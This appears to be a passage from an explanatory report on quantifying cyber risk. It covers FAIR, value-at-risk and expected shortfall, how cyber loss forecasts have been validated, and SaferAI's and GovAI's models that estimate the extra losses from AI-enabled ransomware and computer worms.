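FAIR allows verbal ratings, but only as labels for numbers. In an example scale from The Open Group, "low" means an average annual loss of $10,000 to $99,999 and "moderate" means $100,000 to $999,999, so the risk to the customer records would be moderate. Management has to approve the scale, because it reflects how much loss the organization will tolerate.

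The Open Group also provides two warnings for a low loss event frequency, each describing a condition that the expected loss doesn't show. "Fragile" means that attempts are common and only one control stops them. "Unstable" means that losses are rare only because few people try to cause them, and no control would stop them if more people tried. The second warning would apply to an AI model with weak safeguards that nobody has yet wanted to misuse.

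### Cyber value-at-risk

Value-at-risk is the loss that, with a stated probability, will not be exceeded in a given period. The value-at-risk at level α is the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α, where L is the loss in the period. It is one point on the loss exceedance curve. In the example, the 95% value-at-risk for a year is $1.19 million, almost five times the expected annual loss. It is zero at any level below 67%, because most years have no loss.

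Value-at-risk comes from finance, where it spread in the 1990s after the bank J.P. Morgan published its method for calculating potential trading losses. A bank with a one-day 95% value-at-risk of $10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. *Using Scenario Analysis for Managing Technology Risk*, published by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security managers, describes a similar "technology-value-at-risk". It draws on the distributions that banks use to decide how much capital to hold against operational failures.

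The World Economic Forum's *Partnering for Cyber Resilience* (2015) brought cyber value-at-risk to a wider audience. SecurityWeek (2015) reported that the Forum developed it with the consulting firm Deloitte to help organizations assess how exposed they are to attack, what their key assets are worth and who might attack them. Deloitte's *Cyber Value at Risk in the Netherlands* then turned the concept into a working model and applied it to that country.

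FAIR and cyber value-at-risk are compatible because FAIR builds a loss distribution and value-at-risk summarizes one. Value-at-risk comes from finance and is harder to check when applied to cyber losses. A bank can compare its one-day value-at-risk with about 250 days of trading results a year, while a company with an annual cyber value-at-risk gets one result a year.

### Losses beyond the quantile

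Value-at-risk doesn't show how bad the losses beyond it could be. Suppose the company in the example bought insurance that covered all annual losses above $2 million. Its 95% value-at-risk would still be $1.19 million, even though the policy would remove the losses most likely to bankrupt it.

The usual remedy is expected shortfall, which at the 95% level is the average loss over the worst 5% of years. It equals E[L | L > VaR] when the loss distribution has no jump at the value-at-risk. Expected shortfall is about $3.3 million without the insurance and $1.8 million with it. Without the insurance, the worst 5% of years contribute about $163,000 (5% of $3.3 million) to the expected annual loss, or two-thirds of the total.

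The difference is much larger for catastrophes. The imaginary AI service in the first table of this report has a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion in a year. Its 95% value-at-risk is $10 million, and its 95% expected shortfall is $244 million. If the worst loss were $10 trillion instead, the value-at-risk would stay the same, but the expected shortfall would rise to about $200 billion.

Adding up separate value-at-risk figures can also understate the combined risk. If two independent projects each have a 4% chance of losing $10 million in a given year, each has a 95% value-at-risk of zero, because it loses nothing in 96% of years. But a company that runs both has a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so its 95% value-at-risk is $10 million. The expected shortfall is $8 million for each project and $10.3 million for the pair, so adding up the separate figures overstates the combined risk.

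The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its 2016 rules for trading losses. A drawback of expected shortfall is that it depends on the size of very rare losses, for which there is the least evidence.

### Testing the arithmetic

In *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Wang, Neil and Fenton tested how accurately a spreadsheet tool for FAIR performs the method's calculations. The tool accepts only triangular distributions as inputs, although the standard allows any distribution. To save time, it also reuses stored results from earlier simulations and interpolates between them.

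The researchers built an alternative using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. They compared both versions with one million direct simulations of the same FAIR model. They measured the gap between two distributions p and q using J divergence, ∫(p − q) ln(p/q) dx, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

With triangular inputs, both versions came close to the direct simulation. The average divergence across seven tests was 0.024 for the tool and 0.023 for the network. But when event frequency followed distributions with a long upper tail, the tool's average divergence rose to 0.61, while the network's was 0.01. The table shows each method's 99th-percentile annual loss.

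| Frequency distribution | FAIR tool | Bayesian network | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 29,705 | 43,254 | 42,892 |
| Lognormal | 7,305 | 10,034 | 10,218 |
| Gamma | 14,275 | 20,927 | 20,663 |

The tool's figures were about 30% too low in all three cases, but its average losses were close to correct, so an analyst who checked only the averages would have missed the problem. In a test where the number of events followed a binomial distribution and losses followed a triangular one, however, the tool's 99th percentile was 19% too high.

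Neil and Fenton also worked for Agena, the company whose software ran the Bayesian network, so they had an interest in its success. Still, the direct simulation is a fair standard for this comparison, and the tool lost the long tails because it used triangles.

In these tests, Wang and colleagues gave the methods the same assumed distributions and checked whether they produced the same answer. They did not compare the results with actual cyber losses, so even perfect agreement would show only that the arithmetic was right. In the customer-records example, a million simulated years would typically give an average within about $1,200 of $246,000. If criminals actually made 40 attempts a year instead of the assumed 4, the correct figure would be $2.46 million, but the simulation would still give about $246,000.

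## How cyber loss forecasts have fared

A cyber forecast needs to be checked against later losses, even if its arithmetic is correct. Few forecasters publish that comparison, and most published comparisons cover how often an event happens across a large population. There is much less evidence on how well forecasts predict a single company's losses, or disasters that hit many companies at once.

### Backtests by vendors

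Cyentia, a research firm that analyses security incidents, forecasts how likely an organization is to have an incident in the next year. Its *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* fits the firm's model three times, using only data up to June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023, and compares each one-year forecast with what followed. The actual trend stayed within the confidence interval all three times. The 2021 forecast came closest. The 2022 forecast showed an increase, but incidents rose much more steeply. The 2023 forecast captured the faster growth but may have missed a flattening towards the end.

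Three out of three is weak evidence that the intervals are the right width. The write-up doesn't give the number of incidents behind the trend or the probability attached to the intervals. If they were 90% intervals, a well-calibrated model would get three out of three 73% of the time, but a model whose intervals really held only 60% of outcomes would do so 22% of the time. Cyentia also ran the test in hindsight, so the people who chose the model's form could see the later data, even though the model wasn't fitted to it. Cyentia has promised to repeat the test regularly, which would help with both the small number of results and the hindsight.

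Safe Security, which sells cyber risk software, tested its Interactive Cost Model, which forecasts the cost of an attack, on eight ransomware attacks with publicly disclosed costs. These ranged from $650,000 for the city of Quincy, Illinois, to $209 million for the packaging company WestRock. The attacks came to light between early 2019 and May 2022, and none was in the database used to develop the model. All eight costs fell within the predicted ranges, and four were within 25% of the model's expected cost.

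Safe Security, a vendor, was testing its own product on a few cases that it selected. Companies that disclose a cost may also differ from those that don't. Safe Security didn't know what safeguards the victims had, so it considered a best case with all relevant safeguards and a worst case with none. This widened the forecast range, making it more likely to include the actual loss. The four largest misses were all underestimates, at companies that lost significant revenue or had their business interrupted.

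Some of the "actual" costs were themselves estimates. Benchmark Electronics, a manufacturer, spent $12.7 million on recovery and projected that it would lose $15 million to $60 million in revenue. Safe Security used the midpoint of that range and scored the model against a total of $50.2 million, although the true figure could have been from about $28 million to $73 million.

No company appears to have published a comparison of its own FAIR estimates with its later losses. Banks may have done so privately, since they keep detailed loss records and have good reasons not to share them. Resilience's *Frequency modeling alone can't validate a FAIR estimate* argues that FAIR is sound as a taxonomy but has "no built-in mechanism" for testing estimates against reality. Resilience sells cyber insurance and risk analysis, so it has a commercial interest in making this argument. FAIR does require analysts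 to document their assumptions, which would at least make a test possible.

The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, publishes some estimates that outsiders could score. Its website How Material Is That Hack? estimates the eventual cost of disclosed breaches, using analysis from Safe Security, according to the institute's *FAIR-MAM One Year Out*. Scoring these estimates would test severity but not frequency, because every breach on the site has already happened.

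Loss data have discredited at least one simpler method. A well-known rule from Ponemon, a research institute, estimates the cost of a data breach at $150 per stolen record. Cyentia compared the rule with actual losses and found that it routinely overestimated them by $10 million and greatly underestimated some very large ones. The FAIR Institute's *Drawing FAIR™ Conclusions from Cyentia's Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS)* recommends FAIR's "accurate and usefully precise ranges" instead, but the flat rate's errors don't show that those ranges are accurate.

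### Exploit prediction

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a cyber forecast that receives far more testing. Every day, it gives each published software flaw a probability that somebody will try to exploit it within 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores. EPSS's developers see attempts to exploit about 12,000 different flaws a month, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, so they can compare the forecasts with thousands of events.

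*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports the most detailed test, which evaluated version 3. The developers trained the model on data from November 2021 to October 2022, recorded its forecasts on December 1, and counted exploitation attempts through December 30. When they grouped the flaws by forecast probability, the share that attackers tried to exploit in each group was close to that probability, so the forecasts were well calibrated.

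EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS improved on this by nearly 60%, which is a substantial gain. But the developers overstate the achievement when they call the score "objectively very low", because a low Brier score is easy to get when few events happen.

The developers also measure how well EPSS ranks flaws, using the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers later exploit, and recall is the share of exploited flaws that the system flagged. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of all flaws that are exploited. The usual comparison is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 and isn't designed to predict attacks.

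| Test data | System | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | CVSS version 3 | 0.05 |
| December 2022 | EPSS version 1 | 0.30 |
| December 2022 | EPSS version 2 | 0.43 |
| December 2022 | EPSS version 3 | 0.78 |
| May 2026 | EPSS version 4 | 0.51 |
| May 2026 | EPSS version 5 | 0.63 |

The 2026 figures come from Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, which announced the current version in June 2026. Their measure seems to be the same as the earlier one, but Empirical describes it only in outline. The developers widened the range of activity that counts as exploitation between the two measurements, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.51 doesn't mean that version 4 was worse than version 3. Empirical, which maintains the model, says it refined the calibration but gives no figure for it, so the Brier score from December 2022 appears to be the latest available.

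Regular scoring also showed the developers that version 3 was becoming slightly less accurate over its two years of use. A company that never checks its FAIR estimates would have no such warning.

Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* argues that critics should judge EPSS's more than 250,000 forecasts together, rather than cite a single attack on a low-rated flaw as proof that EPSS failed, as people often do.

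FIRST does not release the model or its underlying data, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, so outsiders can't fully repeat the developers' tests, but they can compare the published scores with other records. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) looked up the scores of new flaws 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each system. They then counted how many of the selected flaws a US government agency added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

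| | Flaws published March 17 to December 31, 2025 | Flaws published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from a random selection | 2 | 0.6 |

CVSS gives so many flaws a score of 9.8 that its result depends on how the analyst breaks ties. A different tie-break could have raised its 2025 total to 9 at most, so EPSS would still have led that year. The 2026 difference of one flaw means little, because CVSS's total could have been anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on the tie-break.

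EPSS missed 24 of the 40 flaws in 2025, a much poorer result than its developers' own tests would suggest. One reason is that new flaws have little history, while 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old, according to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*. The government catalogue is also much narrower than the set of exploited flaws that EPSS is meant to predict. In December 2022 it listed only 5.9% of the flaws that attackers were trying to exploit. The study therefore tests whether EPSS is useful for choosing what to fix, but doesn't test its calibration.

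Even a perfectly calibrated EPSS score would not forecast losses. It counts failed attempts, including those on systems that don't have the flaw. It also covers attempts anywhere in the world, and Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than 10% of organizations. In FAIR's terms, EPSS helps estimate how often attackers will try, but the probability that they succeed and the cost if they do must come from other sources.

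### Insurers' losses and capital

Cyber insurance premiums are a kind of loss forecast, and insurers lose money when they get it wrong. The usual check is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims. A surge in ransomware claims during the COVID-19 pandemic pushed the US cyber ratio above 50%, and insurers raised prices in response. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), by the association of US state insurance regulators, shows that total premiums rose 61% in 2021 and 48% in 2022. Among US-based insurers, the average premium per policy rose from about $690 in 2020 to $1,860 in 2022. Some of this increase may reflect larger policies, but NAIC links the growth mainly to the worsening threat.

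Insurers then seem to have charged more than they needed to. NAIC cites an estimate by the broker Howden that claims and expenses together have averaged 70% of premiums, leaving a large profit, and that global prices have fallen 22% from their mid-2022 peak. US losses have since grown again. The loss ratio rose 4.3 points to 53.0% in 2025, the first year above 50% since the ransomware surge, according to *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. Prices still fell in early 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Christopher Graham, an analyst at the rating agency AM Best, told Reinsurance News that prices rose immediately during the earlier surge, but this time they are still falling as losses grow.

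The episode suggests that insurers learned about ransomware from their claims rather than from their models. The evidence is imperfect, because competition can push prices down even when insurers expect higher losses. Results for individual insurers are even harder to interpret. Among the 20 largest US groups in 2024, loss ratios ranged from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr. Skill may explain part of this range, but so may differences in customers or one or two very large claims.

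Insurers also have to forecast extreme years, to hold enough capital to survive them. A common standard is the 99.5% value-at-risk, the loss with a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded in a year. *Cyber risk within capital models* (Grewal and Cartagena, 2024) warns insurers not to rely heavily on backtests of these forecasts. Cyber insurance is relatively new, so claims records are short. Attackers also change their methods quickly, whereas weather risks stay relatively stable from year to year, so old cyber claims may be a poor guide to future losses.

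A decade without a 1-in-200-year loss is also weak evidence that the model is right. Such a decade would be 95% likely if the model were right, and 82% likely if losses that large actually came once in 50 years.

Grewal and Cartagena recommend other checks, such as varying the assumptions, working through disaster scenarios with security experts and asking independent reviewers to challenge the results. They consider it crucial to run several vendors' catastrophe models on the same portfolio, because each model contains expert judgements that its vendor may not explain. Most of the London market capital modelling teams they interviewed were at "very early stages of feeling confident" in their approach.

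Different statistical methods can produce very different loss estimates from the same data. *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds*, an article on Risk.net, describes work by a researcher at the European Securities and Markets Authority who found this when applying several techniques to past cyber losses at financial firms. An insurer who sees such disagreement has reason not to trust any one model. Agreement would be less informative, because vendors could all be making the same mistake about a kind of disaster that has rarely happened.

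### NotPetya

In June 2017, attackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to accounting software widely used in Ukraine. It spread automatically between computers and wiped data at companies in many countries. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk estimated its loss at up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

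A FAIR analyst working for Maersk in 2016 would probably have asked who wanted to attack Maersk and how often they would try. Even with correct answers, the analyst would have missed this loss, because the attackers were targeting Ukraine. The analyst could have written a scenario about malware spreading from a supplier, but would have had almost no past cases to estimate its frequency from.

NotPetya also hurt insurers that had not meant to cover cyberattacks. Merck, for example, claimed under its property policies. Actuaries call this unintended exposure "non-affirmative" cyber risk. Grewal and Cartagena note that in a survey the Bank of England published in 2019, some insurers judged their non-affirmative exposure comparable to major US natural catastrophes. An insurer that modelled only its cyber policies would have left these claims out.

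Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. Lopez and colleagues report that the argument failed, and that the insurance market Lloyd's of London has since told its members to exclude state-sponsored attacks. The same attack could therefore cost insurers a different amount today even if it did the same damage.

One event also provides very little evidence about how often to expect another. If NotPetya was the only attack of its kind in twenty years, and such attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the standard 90% confidence interval for that rate would run from about once in four years to once in 390 years.

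### Academic reviews and Jones's reply

Researchers have long complained about the lack of validation. Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) classified work published between 1981 and 2008 by its assumptions and by how it had been tested. It found that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear", even though researchers had borrowed established techniques from economics and reliability engineering.

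More recent reviews have found much the same problem. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) looked at methods for systems in which computers control physical equipment. Researchers had mostly demonstrated these methods on case studies, and ten had no empirical setting and relied only on their authors' knowledge. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports moderate confidence that risk models help companies organize their thinking, but finds little validation against real incidents. It also warns that when the same experts supply a model's inputs and later validate it, they may approve a result simply because it matches what they already believed.

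Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from studies of actual harm. They found that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional, so ordinary statistical methods may be usable. They also found that researchers dispute whether data breaches are becoming more frequent, which means two forecasters could start from different views of the past.

Woods and Böhme warn mainly about misjudging the effect of safeguards. In simple comparisons, organizations that spend more on security suffer more breaches. Suppose a bank faces 1,000 attacks a year and stops 99% of them, while a shop faces 20 and stops 90%. The bank has the better defences but suffers ten breaches to the shop's two. A model that ignored the number of attacks might predict breaches well and still imply that the bank should spend less on security, so a good forecasting record doesn't prove that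 a model is right about a safeguard's effect. Woods and Böhme find that when studies account for threat and exposure, better security does go with fewer breaches, especially when researchers measure security in several ways.

Some practitioners doubt that modelling cyber losses is worthwhile. In *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, calls modelling the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". Jack Jones, who created FAIR, responds to such doubts in *Precise cyber modelling 'a pipe dream', expert says* by urging banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy instead.

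Jones's distinction is a good one. By accuracy he in effect means calibration, and even a range as wide as $17,000 to $2.4 million can be well calibrated. FAIR's inability to predict a loss to the nearest dollar is not a reason to reject it. But a range can still be a guess, and an analyst can always make a range accurate by making it too wide to be useful. The public record doesn't show whether companies that use FAIR meet Jones's standard.

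### Frequency, severity and systemic loss

The evidence is strongest for forecasts of incident frequency across many firms. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) tested loss forecasts using a rolling window (fitting a model to one stretch of past data, scoring it on the next, then moving forward and repeating). Sorting incidents by type did little to help forecast their severity, and the paper recommends that insurers use the types only for frequency. Forecasters can get frequencies roughly right because they have many events to learn from, although a sudden change such as the one in 2022 can still make their forecasts wrong. A company applying such a rate to itself has to adjust for its own exposure and defences, which adds error that a test on the whole population won't reveal.

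The record supports using a wide range to forecast the size of a loss at one firm, and updating it often. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Chubb's average claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue was about $4.4 million in 2025. That was twice the 2024 average and nearly seven times the 2021 average, so an estimate that was accurate in 2021 would have been far too low by 2025. Claims from small and medium-sized businesses were stable over the latest year.

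No published test supports a precise probability for a systemic cyber loss. Estimates of AI catastrophe most resemble this kind of forecast, but they have no past events to draw on. Even without knowing whether to expect a repeat of NotPetya every four years or every four hundred, an insurer can still work out what one would cost and hold enough capital to survive it.

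## How researchers put numbers on harm enabled by AI

The most complete numerical models of AI risk come from outside the AI companies. SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the companies' frameworks, has modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model converts an AI system's test scores into an expected annual loss in dollars. SaferAI started with cyberattacks because criminals already use AI in them and because, as FAIR shows, analysts can measure much of the harm in money.

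### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Analysts list the possible attackers, targets and types of attack, then select a few combinations to represent the rest.
2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does.
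3. Quantify the baseline. Analysts estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident records and reports from police and security companies.
4. Pick indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Map the indicators to the factors. Specialists estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
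6. Aggregate. A Monte Carlo simulation, as in a FAIR analysis, combines the specialists' ranges into a distribution of annual loss.

The factors are close to FAIR's. The number of attackers times the attempts each makes corresponds to FAIR's threat event frequency, the probability of success to its vulnerability, and the harm to its loss magnitude. But SaferAI adds up the losses of all the victims in a scenario, whereas a FAIR analysis covers one organization. FAIR also has no equivalent of the fourth and fifth steps, which make each factor depend on a test score. Once specialists have mapped test scores to factor values, a developer can look up the estimated risk of a new system without consulting them again.

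*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The attackers range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs. The others include ransomware gangs, sellers of stolen passwords and states that sabotage power companies.

They split the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. In this model, an attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds, so its probability is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance that a tactic succeeds given that the one before it did. This leaves out partial success. A gang that steals a company's files but fails to encrypt them counts as a failure, although some gangs now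 extort money with stolen files alone.

### A ransomware scenario from test score to annual loss

In one scenario, gangs of about ten experienced criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a known flaw in internet-facing software, copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

SaferAI built the baseline from public reports. It started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its makers, and assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size. It narrowed these to the 40% that attack companies this small, then to the 40% of that group that both steal and encrypt files, and then to the 29% of the remainder that break in through software flaws, which left about ten gangs. SaferAI estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. It got 150 based on how much work ten people can do, 350 based on records of successful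 attacks, and 400 based on how often a gang would need a payment to stay motivated. It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

Nine tactics in the scenario could fail, and multiplying the most likely values for their probabilities of success gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of succeeding. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and their average payment is $550,000.

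SaferAI uses two benchmarks as its AI indicators. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. BountyBench informs the estimates for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the early tactics. Cybench informs most of the other estimates, including those for the ransom negotiation, though SaferAI acknowledges that neither benchmark fits that step well.

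SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and described each AI system by the hardest task it could solve. This works badly for systems that solve some hard tasks and fail easy ones. The best agent with published BountyBench results solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

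The table shows the most likely value of each factor in the baseline, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical system that solves the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from the two benchmarks. The AI columns use estimates from simulated experts.

| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Hardest tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
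| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Successful attacks per year | 130 | 280 | 620 |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product: annual loss | $100 million | $260 million | $590 million |

Multiplying the most likely values makes the three columns comparable, but Murray and colleagues warn that the product has no clear statistical meaning. Their own results come from 100,000 simulated draws from the full ranges. With late-2025 AI, the most likely annual loss is $103 million, with a 90% interval from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With the hardest tasks solved, the most likely loss is $196 million, with an interval from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

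The simulated losses are lower than the products in the table partly because a low value for any one tactic lowers the overall probability of success. SaferAI's baseline of $102 million is a simple product, so its closeness to the simulated $103 million doesn't show that AI added nothing. But the uncertainty is much larger than the estimated effect of AI. The interval for late-2025 AI covers a factor of 200, while the product in the table rises less than sixfold from the first column to the last.

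The intervals also describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. The $1.75 billion is therefore not a value-at-risk, and readers can't derive a loss exceedance curve from these figures. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may want the probability of exceeding a given loss, and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

### Human and simulated experts

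This is the only one of the nine scenarios in which human experts estimated the effect of AI. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who accepted took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them as a group and then revise them. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. The study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

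For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. To test the substitution, SaferAI also ran the simulation on the ransomware scenario and compared the results with the human experts' estimates.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Close agreement is easier for probabilities because they can't exceed 100%. If a tactic already succeeds 70% of the time without AI, an expert can estimate that AI adds at most 30 percentage points. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower than the humans'. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and in some cases the humans' estimated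 increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same language model. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the distribution of total loss based on the humans' estimates developed a heavier tail, while the distribution based on the simulated experts' estimates showed no clear pattern. Some simulated estimates fell when the AI could solve harder tasks, although the prompt stated that the AI could still solve all the easier ones.

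The comparison can't show which group was more accurate, because nobody knows the true values. The nine humans may have overestimated the danger, but if they were right, the eight models that rely on simulated experts probably underestimate how much AI adds to the risk.

### Results across the nine models

With late-2025 AI, estimated losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models. The largest relative increase was for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs, because AI can research victims and write convincing personal messages. Estimated losses fell in the other two models, which covered espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies.

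Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. SaferAI fits many of its quantities with a PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6 for a minimum a, most likely value m and maximum b. Suppose the baseline number of gangs has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, which gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI will create more gangs and raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of 8 to 16, the mean falls to 12.

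SaferAI also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. Because the factors multiply, it used logarithms. A factor's share is ln(U/B) divided by the sum of the absolute values of ln(U/B) for all the factors, where B is the factor's mean in the baseline and U is its mean with AI. When the same formula is applied to the most likely values in the ransomware table, the probability of success accounts for 59% of the increase with late-2025 AI, the number of gangs for 20%, the loss per attack for 13% and the number of attempts for 8%. No factor was the largest contributor in all nine models, and the number of attempts never was.

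Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think the models could help rank risks and show their direction. Even that use needs caution, because the width of the simulated experts' ranges may have reversed the direction in two of the nine models.

The risk models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no safeguards. To estimate the risk remaining after safeguards, which is the subject of Anthropic's risk reports, a developer would need to include the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because determined attackers can currently get past the safeguards on most AI models, but they say it will matter more as safeguards improve.

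### Outcomes and benchmark ceilings

SaferAI has not yet tested its estimates of AI's effect against real incidents. The closest thing to a test is a check of its ransomware baseline, in which the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. SaferAI assumed that the gangs include 100 of the world's roughly 3,000 ransomware affiliates and that the rest earn similar amounts, which implies a global total of about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

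The agreement is encouraging, but the figure of 3,000 is SaferAI's own estimate, and a different estimate would have changed the result. The check also covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up 80% of the loss per attack in the baseline.

The method depends on benchmarks that separate stronger systems from weaker ones. SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because no system had come close to solving them, but scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted in late 2025. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then, so Cybench probably no longer separates the strongest models of 2026. BountyBench left more room for improvement, with a top published score of 12.5%, but its public leaderboard was already out of date when SaferAI used it.

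Once a system solves the hardest task on SaferAI's scale, every more capable system gets the same risk estimate, even though developers most need estimates for those systems. SaferAI plans to add other evidence, including incident reports and tests in which AI attacks realistic simulated networks.

### Asking for the total directly

A critic of SaferAI's work argued in an online discussion that experts would probably give better estimates if researchers described a new AI system and asked them directly how much annual damage it would cause. Experts may know a lot about a system that its score on two benchmarks doesn't capture. They can also allow for people's reactions. Criminals will launch more attacks if attacks become more profitable, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. A model that multiplies fixed factors leaves these reactions out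 unless the experts considered them when estimating each factor.

In the ransomware baseline, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If AI could solve the hardest benchmark tasks, the most likely values imply that each gang would collect about $6.5 million. That increase would surely attract new gangs, and it's unclear whether the estimate of 18 gangs allows for this. But if companies responded by halving the attackers' chance of success, the annual loss would fall from $590 million to $295 million.

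SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. They cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a quantity into parts improved estimates, but acknowledged that the benefit might disappear when the model recombines the answers. They also pointed out that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind, and that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. A defender deciding which stage of an attack to block needs the separate factors.

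They added that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a poor reason to prefer such questions. Experts who agree about each factor but disagree about the total must disagree about how the factors combine, and using the researchers' own model hides that disagreement.

Both sides have a point, and it may be best to ask each expert to estimate the total directly as well as answer the questions the model uses to calculate it. A large gap between the two totals would suggest that the model is missing something or that the expert's answers are inconsistent. SaferAI hopes to make this comparison but has not had the time or money.

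### AI-enabled computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Their report for GovAI is about worms, which are programs that spread between computers on their own, and especially those that destroy or encrypt data, as NotPetya did. They argue that the main obstacle to making one is finding an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software remotely without the victim clicking on anything. In April 2017, hackers leaked such exploits from the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, attackers had used them in NotPetya and another destructive worm, WannaCry.

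The researchers surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Each wave had 17 to 21 respondents, who considered two scenarios. In one, AI stops improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months, and anyone can download the AI without safeguards.

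Halstead and Righetti's risk model combined estimates of how many attackers could launch a worm, how willing they would be and how much damage it would do. The model implies that the AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The results usually agreed to within a factor of ten, whether they were based on estimates from the researchers, the experts or the superforecasters. But these results weren't independent, because the respondents had read an early version of the report and the researchers supplied the same damage range, $1 billion to $150 billion, for both groups.

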